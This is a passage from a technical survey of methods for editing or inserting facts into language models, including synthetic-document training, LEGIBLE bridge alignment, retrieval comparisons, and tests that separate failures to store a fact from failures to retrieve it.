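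Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore tried to measure how deeply a model holds an implanted fact. Their tests cover three properties:

- **Generality.** The fact should affect answers several logical steps away, such as rough numerical estimates that depend on it.
- **Robustness.** The model should keep to the fact when someone challenges it or when it examines its own answer.
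- **Internal representation.** Linear probes should find that the model's hidden states for the fact resemble those for things it really knows.

Putting the fact in the prompt and editing the weights directly both failed to implant facts deeply. Training on synthetic documents often succeeded, producing beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge. However, beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were easier to dislodge, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' models abandoned implausible edits when they reasoned in writing but kept the plausible edits in FictBio.

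The failure of prompting is compatible with RippleEdits, where a fact in the prompt did better than an edit, because the two studies test different things. The RippleEdits prompt instructs the model to imagine that the fact is true and then work out what follows, while Slocum and colleagues also test whether the model will defend the fact. A model can reason correctly from a premise that it would give up when challenged.

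Success on the generality test is harder to interpret. A model that writes many documents about a misplaced tower will also invent supporting details, so the documents are likely to state some of the fact's consequences outright. The target model may have learned a consequence from the documents instead of inferring it. This may not matter for alignment experiments, which aim to produce a model that behaves as if the fact were true, but it matters a great deal when testing whether training can make a fact propagate by itself.

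### When the training text contains the answer

Shi collected 213 MQuAKE questions in which the first hop is the edited fact and the second hop is an older fact. The answers should not have been in the training text, but 31 of them leaked into it as words in phrases such as "which Asian country". Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the edit gave an accuracy of 0.30 on all three models Shi tested. Without those 31 questions, accuracy was 0.20 to 0.22.

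These figures imply that the fine-tuned models answered roughly 80% of the 31 questions correctly, about four times their rate on the others. The 31 questions were not inherently easier, since on the same chains with the original facts, the unedited models scored 0.51 to 0.54 with those questions included and 0.50 to 0.53 without them. If a few stray words can have this effect, text written to spell out consequences could have a much larger one.

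The main doubt about the 89.0% that Gao and colleagues report for MQuAKE is that the training data, with 30 to 40 practice questions per fact, may include many of the test answers, already linked to the right person. The practice questions for King's Vietnamese citizenship ask for the country's capital, official language, currency, highest mountain and dialing code, and MQuAKE's questions also often ask for a country's capital or official language. Gao and colleagues reworded the test questions and accuracy hardly changed (82.8% against 83.0% with chain of thought), but the answers stayed the same. They do not report accuracy separately for questions whose answers were absent from the training data.

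A small version of their method did much worse in Shi's experiments. Shi had models of 7 to 8 billion weights write about five multi-step questions per edit and answer them with the new fact in the prompt. The trained models scored 0.34 to 0.38 on the 213 questions, a few points above plain fine-tuning and well below the unedited models' scores on the original chains. With fewer practice questions, it is less likely that one matches the test, which would explain the drop. But Shi also used no background stories and much smaller models, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused it. Gao and colleagues found that halving the number of questions made little difference, though they still had at least three times as many as Shi.

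CaKE's own questions were designed to avoid leaks, yet a model can answer most of the benchmark by producing the inserted object. That object is the final answer in 241 of the 300 two-hop cases on which Shi tested Qwen2.5. On questions where it is only an intermediate step, training on CaKE's data worked no better than training on paraphrases, as the next section explains.

The evidence that training on consequences teaches a model to infer new ones is therefore weaker than the headline scores suggest. It is strongest where the generated text could not have contained the answer, as in Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant continuations, and for questions that compare or count several facts. On ReCoE, a benchmark of six such kinds of reasoning, multi-step practice raised Qwen3's average accuracy without chain of thought from 65.5% to 78.9%. These questions are stronger evidence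 because a count or difference across several edited facts is less likely to be the answer to a practice question about one of them.

### Supplying the fact when the question comes

The alternative to this training is retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the weights alone and finds relevant text when somebody asks a question. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared it with two kinds of fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. (They are not the Yang group that studied latent reasoning in LLaMA-2.) They collected Wikipedia descriptions of events in the United States in 2024, after their three models' training data ended, and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 write over 10,000 multiple-choice questions from them. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

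| Model, 7 billion weights | No new knowledge | Fine-tuning on the raw text | Retrieval | Fine-tuning on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| LLaMA-2 | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| LLaMA-2, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Training on the raw text raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points, while retrieval more than doubled it. This agrees with the biography experiments, in which models memorized a text without being able to answer questions about it. The raw-text training was also rather weak, because it used a low learning rate and applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which left the MLP layers unchanged.

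Training on questions produced the highest scores, but the test gave this method an advantage. Yang and colleagues trained on questions written by DeepSeek-R1 and tested on questions written by GPT-4. Each model had written two questions from each of the same 200-token passages, so the training set covered the same events as the test and may have contained many of the answers. The trained models also chose among the options with a dedicated classifier, while the models with retrieval had to produce the letter of the right option. The method did nearly as well on QASC, a set of general science questions, which suggests that learning the task format accounts for some of its lead.

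The questions also suit retrieval. Each one comes from a single short passage, so a search that finds the passage gives the model everything it needs. MQuAKE's chains pass through several separate facts, and the search has to find each edited one. Yao and colleagues compared CaKE with MeLLo, a prompting method that fetches edited facts one step at a time. MeLLo answered only 16.1% of the counterfactual questions with the smaller Llama 3 and 6.4% with the 70-billion-weight version. They noted that the models had trouble following MeLLo's pattern of sub-questions, so the low scores reflect the prompt format more than retrieval.

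## A new country of citizenship: written as an answer or as an entity

Practice questions like CaKE's helped little on questions in which the inserted fact is only an intermediate step. Shi attributes this to the hidden state at the phrase that describes the bridge entity. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. When a question asks for the head of state of her country, the model may name her old country's head of state or answer "Japan".

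Both errors appear in the test results. One edit changed the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country of citizenship, Qwen2.5 answered "Latvia" after plain fine-tuning and "Russian" after training on CaKE's data. Another edit moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, but both versions of the model still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

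Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to say "Japan" when a prompt calls for that word, but the second hop requires the model's state at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" to resemble its usual state for Japan. Shi concludes that the model can still reason and that the failure comes from how fine-tuning writes the fact.

### The 213 test questions

Shi took these questions from MQuAKE. In each one, the first hop is an edited fact and the second is a fact that the model already knew:

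$$s \xrightarrow{\ r_1\ } o_1^* \xrightarrow{\ r_2\ } o_2$$

Here $s$ is the person, $o_1^*$ is the inserted object (Japan) and $o_2$ is the answer (Japan's head of state). The inserted object is only the bridge between the person and the answer, so a model can't answer correctly by repeating the word it has learned to produce.

The models usually had both facts. They recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts after the edits, and had known 86% to 91% of the second-hop facts before them. The unedited models scored 0.51 to 0.54 on the same chains with the original facts, which is a more realistic standard for the edited models than 1.00.

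Shi trained a separate LoRA adapter for each edit, on the edited sentence and six paraphrases. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared in the first ten tokens in response to either of two forms of the question.

### Where the second hop uses the bridge

Shi ran two experiments on unedited models to find the layers where the rest of the network uses the bridge phrase. Both used chains from outside the test set.

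To supply the bridge entity directly, Shi ran the model on a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan" and recorded the hidden state at "Japan". Shi then ran a two-hop question and replaced the hidden state at the last token of the bridge phrase with the recorded one, at the same layer. This helped in the early to middle layers and hardly at all in the late ones, so an entity that forms late in the network comes too late to help. A state inserted at layer 2 is still largely present at layer 10, so the layers where replacement works mainly show how late the entity can appear and still be useful.

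In the other experiment, Shi looked for the layer at which the model finishes reading the bridge. For each model, Shi took 242 to 277 chains that it answered correctly and blocked all later tokens from attending to the bridge from a given layer upward. Shi defines the end of reading as the shallowest layer from which blocking leaves at least 90% of the correct answers. Qwen2.5 kept 86% of its correct answers when blocking began at layer 22 and 99% when it began at layer 24.

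| Model | No replacement | Best replacement | Entity named in the prompt | Layers where replacement works | Reading ends at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 2–10 | 24 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0–10 | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 6–12 | 26 |

All the scores are low, partly because Shi didn't check whether the models knew the second fact in these chains and asked each question in only one wording.

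Shi calls the span between the two points the reading window. In Qwen2.5 it runs from layer 2 to layer 24 of 28, so the finding is more about how long the bridge has to look like Japan than about one critical layer. Blocking attention to the bridge from the early layers onward removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers, so the rest evidently did not depend on later tokens attending to it. The information may have traveled through other tokens in the description, or the model may have linked the subject directly to the answer.

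### The bridge after fine-tuning

Shi measured how an edit changes the bridge by comparing its hidden state $h$ in the test question with the unedited model's state $e$ for the new entity, using $\|h - e\|^2 / \|e\|^2$, which is 0 when the states are identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median over the 154 questions with recorded states was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.82 after training on CaKE's data. Training had moved the bridge slightly away from Japan, although the model could now state the new citizenship.

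Shi also compared the state with the unedited model's states for the new and the old country. The state was closer to the new country's in 23% of the questions before the edit and in 37% to 38% after either kind of training. The measure should be read with caution, because the model had no reason to connect the person with the new country before the edit, when the figure was already 23%.

To test whether the difference in distance affects the answer, Shi took edited models and replaced the state at the bridge, at one layer of the reading window, with the unedited model's state for the new entity. On Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 0.21–0.28, depending on the training method, to 0.54 or 0.55. It reached 0.35–0.45 on Llama-3 and 0.45–0.51 on Qwen3. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20.

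Shi's patch is cleaner evidence than the patching results of Biran and colleagues and Dai and colleagues, who counted a question as recovered if any of hundreds of layer pairs worked. Its limitation is that the experimenter has to know the right bridge entity and supply it, so it shows that the second hop works when given that entity.

Fine-tuning seems to have damaged the second hop too, especially in Llama-3, so "intact" is too strong. The same replacement gave 0.68, 0.57 and 0.58 in the unedited models, well above the results in most of the edited ones.

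### A loss on the bridge phrase

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the bridge phrase directly. The target, $e$, is the unedited model's state at layer $t$ for the new object in a sentence such as "This is about Japan". The method adds two terms to the ordinary language-modeling loss. Both use the distance measured above, written here as $D(x, y) = \|x - y\|^2 / \|y\|^2$:

$$L_{\text{read}} = D(b_s,\ e), \qquad L_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s'} D(b_{s'},\ b_{s'}^{0})$$

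$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + w\,(L_{\text{read}} + L_{\text{keep}})$$

- $b_s$ is the state, at layer $t$ of the model in training, for the last token of a phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of $s$". The loss averages over four such descriptions.
- $s'$ runs over three other subjects of the same relation, and $b_{s'}^{0}$ is the unedited model's state for the same phrase about one of them. $L_{\text{keep}}$ holds these states where they were. If one person becomes Japanese, other people's countries should stay the same.
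- $w$ is the weight of the added terms, which Shi set to 3.
- $t$ is the layer where reading ends: 24 for Qwen2.5, 18 for Llama-3 and 26 for Qwen3.

The training text contains no two-hop questions, and the descriptions come from the edited model itself. Given a relation's template, such as "The capital of … is", the model outputs a noun for the answer's role ("capital"), and a program builds the descriptions from that noun.

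The descriptions have to end in a word that refers only to the bridge. Early versions included phrases such as "the continent where $s$ is located". Training pulled the word "located" toward the new entity, and the model answered some three-hop questions with "located". Ending each phrase in a noun or a name raised accuracy on that group from 0.69 to 0.92.

Aligning the bridge at a later layer worked better. When Shi aligned it at layer 10 of Qwen2.5, where reading begins, the state drifted away again to a distance of 0.56 by layer 24, and accuracy on the 213 questions was 0.57 to 0.59. Aligning it at layer 24 left a distance of 0.16 and gave an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.71, because training on a late state also changes the layers below it.

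In a smaller test without $L_{\text{keep}}$, Llama-3 kept only 8% of its correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 30% when the term was included. On Qwen2.5, anchoring 30 subjects per edit instead of three raised the share of these answers kept from 64% to 80%. It did not lower accuracy on two-hop questions, though this was measured on only 27 development questions.

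### Changing only the target

Balesni and colleagues added a loss at the bridge, but it shaped the bridge only for couples in the two-hop training questions. Shi removes that problem by applying the loss to each new fact's own bridge phrase, then tests whether the choice of target still matters. The following control holds the layer, the weight, the descriptions and the protection of other subjects constant.

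| State that the bridge learns to match | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's state for the new entity in "This is about Japan" | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The model's state when it is about to copy the entity's name | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| The model's own bridge state with the new fact in its prompt | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Three other targets did no better than plain fine-tuning, which scored 0.30. Across the three models, the vector that makes the network output the name scored 0.22 to 0.23, the vector for the name as an input token scored 0.25 to 0.27, and the state for an unrelated entity scored 0.15 to 0.23.

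The copying row is the most informative. Its state comes from a prompt that gives a name once and asks the model to repeat it, which it does 99% to 100% of the time. Both this state and the output vector lead the model to produce "Japan", but only this state, which the network computed by processing the word, supports two-hop questions. So a state that is about to produce "Japan" can still support two-hop questions, as long as it also carries what the model has gathered about the country.

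The state with the fact in the prompt works surprisingly badly, given that models propagate such facts fairly well. When the fact is in the prompt, the network may take the new country from that earlier sentence instead of computing it at the bridge phrase, so the state at the phrase would contain little information about the country. Shi doesn't test this.

The input vector failed in Shi's experiment, but input vectors have worked in small models. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built transformers that run the same layers twice. Between the two passes, the network converts its prediction at the bridge into that word's input vector and stores it where later tokens can attend to it. Trained only to predict answers, two of the three designs correctly answered 98% to 100% of questions whose bridge had never been a bridge in training. In those models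 the vector enters the first layer, which always receives entities in that form. Shi placed a similar vector at layer 24, where it doesn't normally occur. In both cases the bridge works when it is in the form that the following layers usually receive.

Zhang and Chen also suggest why ordinary training doesn't produce this form on its own. Language models learn to predict every token, so after "the mother of Ann's" they learn to predict a relation, such as "birthplace", and not the mother's name. In one of their designs, the state that should have supplied the bridge was learning to predict that relation, and the model answered none of the new questions. When they removed this target from the two-hop training sentences, accuracy peaked at 0.81 to 0.98 but later fell to between 0.01 and 0.13. Their entities and sentences are artificial, and the decline is still partly unexplained.

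### Results on the three models

The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions. The last two columns give the share of other facts that Qwen2.5 still answered correctly after an edit. The first of these covers facts with the same relation but a different subject, and the second covers unrelated facts. "Own knowledge" is the unedited model's accuracy on the original chains.

| Method | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3 | Qwen3 | Same relation kept | Unrelated kept |
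|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| CaKE | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Logit-lens loss | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Embed-lens loss | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| LRSD | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

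Adding the practice tasks from *CaKE* to plain fine-tuning did not consistently improve results on these questions, and the bridge stayed as far from the new entity as before. LRSD, Dai and colleagues' method of training middle layers to match later ones, did worse than plain fine-tuning and made the model lose many other facts. Shi ran LRSD with its released settings, but Dai and colleagues had designed it for new facts about drugs and genes, not for edits that contradict facts a model has already learned.

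These questions all name the edited subject, which suits AlphaEdit. It nearly matched the models' own knowledge and left almost every other fact unchanged. LEGIBLE scored 0.15 to 0.18 higher, but it caused Qwen2.5 to lose a third of its answers about other subjects and Llama-3 to lose more than half. LEGIBLE has a stronger case when the edited fact is the second hop, where it scored 0.73 to 0.94 and AlphaEdit almost always failed.

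Several checks reduce the chance that lenient scoring produced LEGIBLE's lead:

- A stricter score rejects any output that names the bridge or the old answer. LEGIBLE then scored 0.50, 0.45 and 0.53 on the three models, against 0.35, 0.30 and 0.37 for own knowledge and 0.15, 0.11 and 0.21 for plain fine-tuning.
- Without the 31 questions whose answers leaked into the training text, LEGIBLE scored 0.66, 0.57 and 0.57.
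- About three quarters of the questions describe the bridge in words that LEGIBLE never trained on. It scored 0.69 on those with Qwen2.5 and 0.75 on the rest.

On RippleEdits questions where the new object is a bridge, LEGIBLE scored 0.63, 0.49 and 0.56, while CaKE scored 0.31, 0.29 and 0.29. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE scored 0.78 on the 213 questions, compared with 0.61 for own knowledge, 0.42 for CaKE and 0.38 for plain fine-tuning. The larger model therefore helped the ordinary methods a little but did not close the gap.

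Across 18 trained versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy on the 213 questions rose with the share of the reading window in which the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one ($r = 0.95$). Many of these versions are variants of LEGIBLE with a different weight or target, so they are not independent. But the relationship also held within plain fine-tuning, CaKE and the logit-lens loss, none of which trains on the distance to the new entity. Models trained with these methods correctly answered 36% to 45% of the questions whose bridge was closer to the new entity in most of the window, and 14% to 24% of the others.

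### Better than the model's own knowledge

It seems odd that a model would reason better with a fact it has just learned than with one from its original training. Part of the difference could come from the questions, since the edited chain ends in a fact about the new country and the original chain ends in a fact about the old one, and the two facts may not be equally well known.

Shi's further experiment avoids this by rewriting facts that Qwen2.5 already held, with their true objects. On the original chains, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.67. On two-hop questions with second relations that LEGIBLE had never trained on, and with untrained descriptions of the bridge, it rose from 0.75 to 0.89, while plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 0.57. (These figures come from a different scoring method, in which another language model judged the answers.)

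Shi infers that models store many of their own facts as answers to produce. For 1,302 works whose authors Qwen2.5 could name, the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten words in 78% of cases at the end of "… was written by". At the bridge phrase in "The person who wrote … died in", it did so in at most 0.1% of cases in any layer from 8 to 26. The logit lens measures only the tendency to produce a word, so this doesn't prove that the author was absent at the bridge. But replacing the bridge state with the model's state for the author raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.39.

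Repairing some facts does not repair the others. After Shi rewrote 120 facts of one relation, accuracy on chains through that relation's other facts was 0.56, compared with 0.54 before.

### Invented people and real entities

Shi also used the benchmark by Balesni and colleagues in which fine-tuning links invented people to real things. For example, a model learns which bridge Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works at and is then asked which city that bridge is in. Shi's version has 18 sets of 20 facts and 1,380 two-hop questions. Each adapter learned all 20 facts in a set at once.

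| Training method | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Embed-lens loss, best weight | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Logit-lens loss, best weight | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Real entity named in the question | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The last row is the upper bound, and LEGIBLE on Llama-3 reached almost three quarters of it. LEGIBLE improved results on 17 of the 18 sets, so the gain doesn't come from a few easy topics.

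However, the training descriptions resemble the test questions more closely here than on MQuAKE. The training uses descriptions such as "the bridge where Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works", and the test question begins by asking the model to consider the bridge where she works. Shi derived the descriptions from the training relations without looking at the questions, but the benchmark has few other ways to describe the bridge. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the MQuAKE result about how the model handles new wordings.

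### Other ways to align the bridge

BRACE, which Tang and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, is meant to produce the same alignment by changing the training text. According to Shi, it attaches descriptions from one shared pool to the bridge entity in every sentence. A model might read "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota" both where Toyota is the object of a fact and where it is the subject, so the shared words should help link the two.

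In Shi's test, BRACE scored 0.36 to 0.37 on the 213 questions, a little above plain fine-tuning. The bridge was closer to the new entity in 42% to 48% of the reading window, no more than after plain fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues designed BRACE for two inserted facts, and Shi had to adapt it to questions with only one. Shi also removed every description that gave away an answer. Trained models tended to produce a description before each name, so the test needed a longer output limit and separate scoring. The results show that BRACE doesn't transfer easily to this setting, but they are weak evidence of how well it works in the setting it was designed for.

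An older proposal is the identity bridge, the training task described earlier in which a model returns each entity it receives. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu first examined a small GPT-2 model trained without this task. They took its state for a first hop, such as "Russ, spouse", and substituted it for "Hay" in "Hay, birthplace". The model never gave the right city for a new combination, so it did not treat "Russ's spouse" and "Hay" as the same person.

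Lin, Chen and Xu explain the remedy with a one-layer model in which each input token $x$ has a row of scores $W_x$, one score for every possible output. The answer is the output with the highest total:

$$f(a, r_1, r_2) = W_a + W_{r_1} + W_{r_2}$$

1. Training on the first hop makes the row for $a$ (Russ) favor $b$ (Hay).
2. Training on the second hop makes the row for $b$ favor $c$ (Showing).
3. The identity examples make the row for $b$ favor $b$ as well.
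4. The rows for $a$ and $b$ now share a preference for $b$. Gradient descent tends to find solutions with as little independent structure as possible, and the simplest one gives the two rows the same other preferences. The row for $a$ therefore comes to favor $c$.

They prove that, with one relation per hop, this model answers all two-hop questions correctly with the identity examples and all of them incorrectly without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result in another simplified setting, where the learned representations of $a$ and $b$ remain nearly perpendicular without identity examples.

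The one-layer model learns a direct link from Russ to Showing and never takes two steps. In larger GPT-2, LLaMA-style, Qwen-style and Gemma-style models, accuracy was close to 100% with one first-hop relation and fell steadily as the number rose to nine, as it did in the one-layer model. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights helped, and the state for "Russ, spouse" then did move toward the state for "Hay".

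Lin, Chen and Xu also argue that ordinary pretraining already supplies something like the identity bridge, since pretrained models can repeat a word on request. If so, it isn't enough for inserted facts to propagate. Given Shi's copying prompt, these models repeat a name almost perfectly, yet fine-tuning on a new citizenship doesn't bring the bridge phrase any closer to the new country. The models lack a link from "the country of citizenship of this person" to their existing state for Japan, and repeating "Japan" doesn't train that link.

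The two studies also disagree about how correct answers arise. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, the questions the models began to answer correctly were those where the subject alone had come to favor the answer, even in prompts that omitted the first relation ("the novel was born in the city of"). Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of direct links between subject and answer. In Shi's models, changing the bridge state alone changed many of the answers, which a direct link would not explain. But more than half of the unedited models' correct answers stayed correct when later tokens could not attend to the bridge, so both routes probably contribute.

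Shi's diagnosis looks like the opposite of the one in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where small models formed a consistent bridge but lacked the second lookup. The second facts probably explain the difference. In the small-model study, the reserved facts had appeared in training only on their own. Shi's second hops concern well-known countries and authors, which appear in many contexts in pretraining data, so the lookup already exists and the new bridge is the weak part.

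### What remains untested

The evidence for LEGIBLE comes from Shi's single-author preprint of November 2026, and nobody else appears to have replicated it. Shi chose the weight, the layers and the number of neighbors using separate questions before the test runs, which reduces the risk of tuning to the test. All the models have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

Most of the experiments gave each edit its own adapter and tested one edit at a time. Putting a thousand corrections in one model would require merging the adapters or choosing one for each question. When Shi rewrote 213 known facts in a single adapter, accuracy on the questions with new second relations rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.89 for separate adapters. Even with one edit at a time, the model loses far too many facts about other subjects for routine use.

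The method also requires knowing which phrase will serve as the bridge. Training on "the country of citizenship of $s$" prepares the model for questions that pass through that description. The tests cover only forward chains of this kind, not reversed questions such as which skaters are citizens of Latvia.

LEGIBLE also needs a target that exists before the edit. It can align a phrase with the model's state for Japan because original training already filled that state with facts about Japan. Balesni and colleagues' invented couples offer no such target, since an unedited model would treat "This is about Hay" as a sentence about dried grass. Shi did not test the method on questions that join two invented facts.

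## Never stored, or stored and not retrieved: how to tell

The methods in the last few sections assume different causes of failure. In a storage failure, the model has learned the inserted fact only as a response to its trained wording, so it can't use the fact in any other way. In a retrieval failure, the model has stored the fact in a usable form, but the computation that needs the fact doesn't access it. Fixing a storage failure requires different training, while a better prompt or a small change inside the network may be enough to fix a retrieval failure.

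A wrong answer to a two-hop question doesn't show whether the new fact was never stored or was stored and not retrieved. Suppose a model has learned to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still answers "the Seine" when asked which river runs through the tower's city. Any of four causes could produce this answer. The model may have learned only to end one particular sentence with "Rome". It may have stored the fact under the tower's name but recall it too late to look up the river. It may not know that the Tiber runs through Rome. Or it may have memorized a direct link between the tower and the Seine.

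Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023), in *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, made an early attempt to separate failures to store a fact from failures to retrieve it. They defined a fact as memorized if some prompt makes the model produce it, and as recallable if the original question does. For 46 factual errors by GPT-3.5, they asked the model for the missing fact by itself, then repeated the original question in the same conversation. They attributed 6 of the errors to recall and the other 40 to memorization.

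The figure of 40 is probably too high. A fact that one prompt fails to retrieve may still be stored, because another prompt might retrieve it. In a larger test, Zheng and colleagues added the opening sentences of the relevant Wikipedia pages to the prompts, without the fact itself, and accuracy rose from 58% to 65%, so some of the facts that seemed to be missing may have needed only a better cue.

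### Rewording the question and offering answers

The simplest test is to reword the direct question. A right answer shows that the fact isn't tied to one wording, but most paraphrases keep the subject's name, so an edit triggered by the name will still pass. Aliases and reversed questions are harder tests. A failure is most informative when the model can answer the same kind of question about other facts, as it could in the biography experiments.

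Multiple-choice questions test recognition. A right choice shows that the model associates the question with the answer, though perhaps only in the trained direction, as when a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name. A wrong choice can also mislead, because the model may have stored the fact but prefer names it has recently learned to produce.

Ranking candidates goes further than a choice among four. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge of a question $q$ by how well the model ranks the answers:

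$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Here $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and $S$ is a score computed from the model. $K_q$ is 1 if every correct answer outranks every wrong one. Some of their scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer. Another score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and a candidate answer. If the probe ranks answers better than every score based only on the output, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

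The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe beat every output score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required that no sample was correct in any wording.

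This is unlikely to be luck, at least for the spouse questions, where the samples contained more than 200 different wrong answers per question on average. The probe's correct training examples were answers that the model gave by default, so a probe that had only learned how likely an answer was would have ranked a never-generated answer near the bottom. But someone had to supply the right answer for the probe to rank it, so the result doesn't show that the model could use that answer in a longer question that depends on it without naming it.

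### Naming the bridge and allowing written steps

A question that names the bridge entity tests the second hop. If the model can't say which river runs through Rome, its failure on the two-hop question isn't evidence about the inserted fact. If it can, the lookup works when "Rome" is in the prompt, but it may still fail when the model has to start from a hidden representation of the city.

A correct answer with chain of thought shows that the model can recall the first fact from the question and reason from it to the answer. It doesn't show that the model could combine the facts internally, because once the model writes the intermediate answer, it can use that answer as input. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since a model fine-tuned to answer immediately may no longer write out steps.

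### Probing and patching

A probe can find a fact that never appears in the output, but it may also learn the fact from its own training data. If a probe is trained on the Eiffel Tower's hidden states with the label "Rome", its success on the tower doesn't show that the model stores that fact. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore tested their probes on people outside the probes' training data. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set and made sure that nobody asked about in a spouse question in one set was an answer in the other.

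They also warned that if most correct examples come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't, the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer instead of which answer is right. To avoid this, they trained their probe only on questions that the model answered correctly by default, and paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. They did not test whether the problem occurs without this precaution.

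All this is harder when only one fact has been inserted, because there is no second one to hold out for testing the probe. The experimenter has to train the probe on older facts, and if the probe then fails on the new fact, that fact may be absent or may just be stored in a different form.

Patching changes the computation, so a successful patch is evidence that the patched state can lead to the answer. Whether it also suggests that the model held the information depends on where the state came from. Dai and colleagues moved a model's own state from one layer to another, which suggests that the model already held the information. Shi used a state from the unedited model, so that patch is not evidence that fine-tuning stored the country anywhere.

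Using the known answer to choose the patch overstates how much knowledge is usable. If each of 784 pairs of layers independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one pair would succeed on 54% of the questions. Neighboring layers behave alike, so the true inflation should be smaller, but it isn't zero. In LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion weights, the best patch with a state from an unrelated question raised chaining accuracy from 12.6% to 20.7%, compared with 40.4% for the best patch with a state from the same question. Choosing the layers on one set of questions and scoring on another would remove this advantage.

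### Facts that models can complete but not recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* applies several of these tests to facts from original training without looking inside the models. The researchers wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Thirteen models answered every question eight times, with and without thinking, the paper's term for written or hidden reasoning. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

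To decide whether a model encodes a fact, the researchers recreated the place where it probably met the fact in training. The model receives the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, about 100 words on average. It then either continues the text or answers a question about it, without thinking. Passing either task counts as encoding. To know the fact, the model must pass all four ordinary questions, two in the article's direction and two reversed. If $E_f$ is the set of encoding tasks for fact $f$, $Q_f$ the set of ordinary questions, and $g(q)$ the share of right answers to $q$, then

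$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The two criteria, with thinking on or off, give five knowledge profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | – |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
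| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly, and 11% to 12% even with thinking. Both encoding and recall were worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% in the first group and 84.6% in the second. Among the Gemma 3 models, increasing the size from 1 to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

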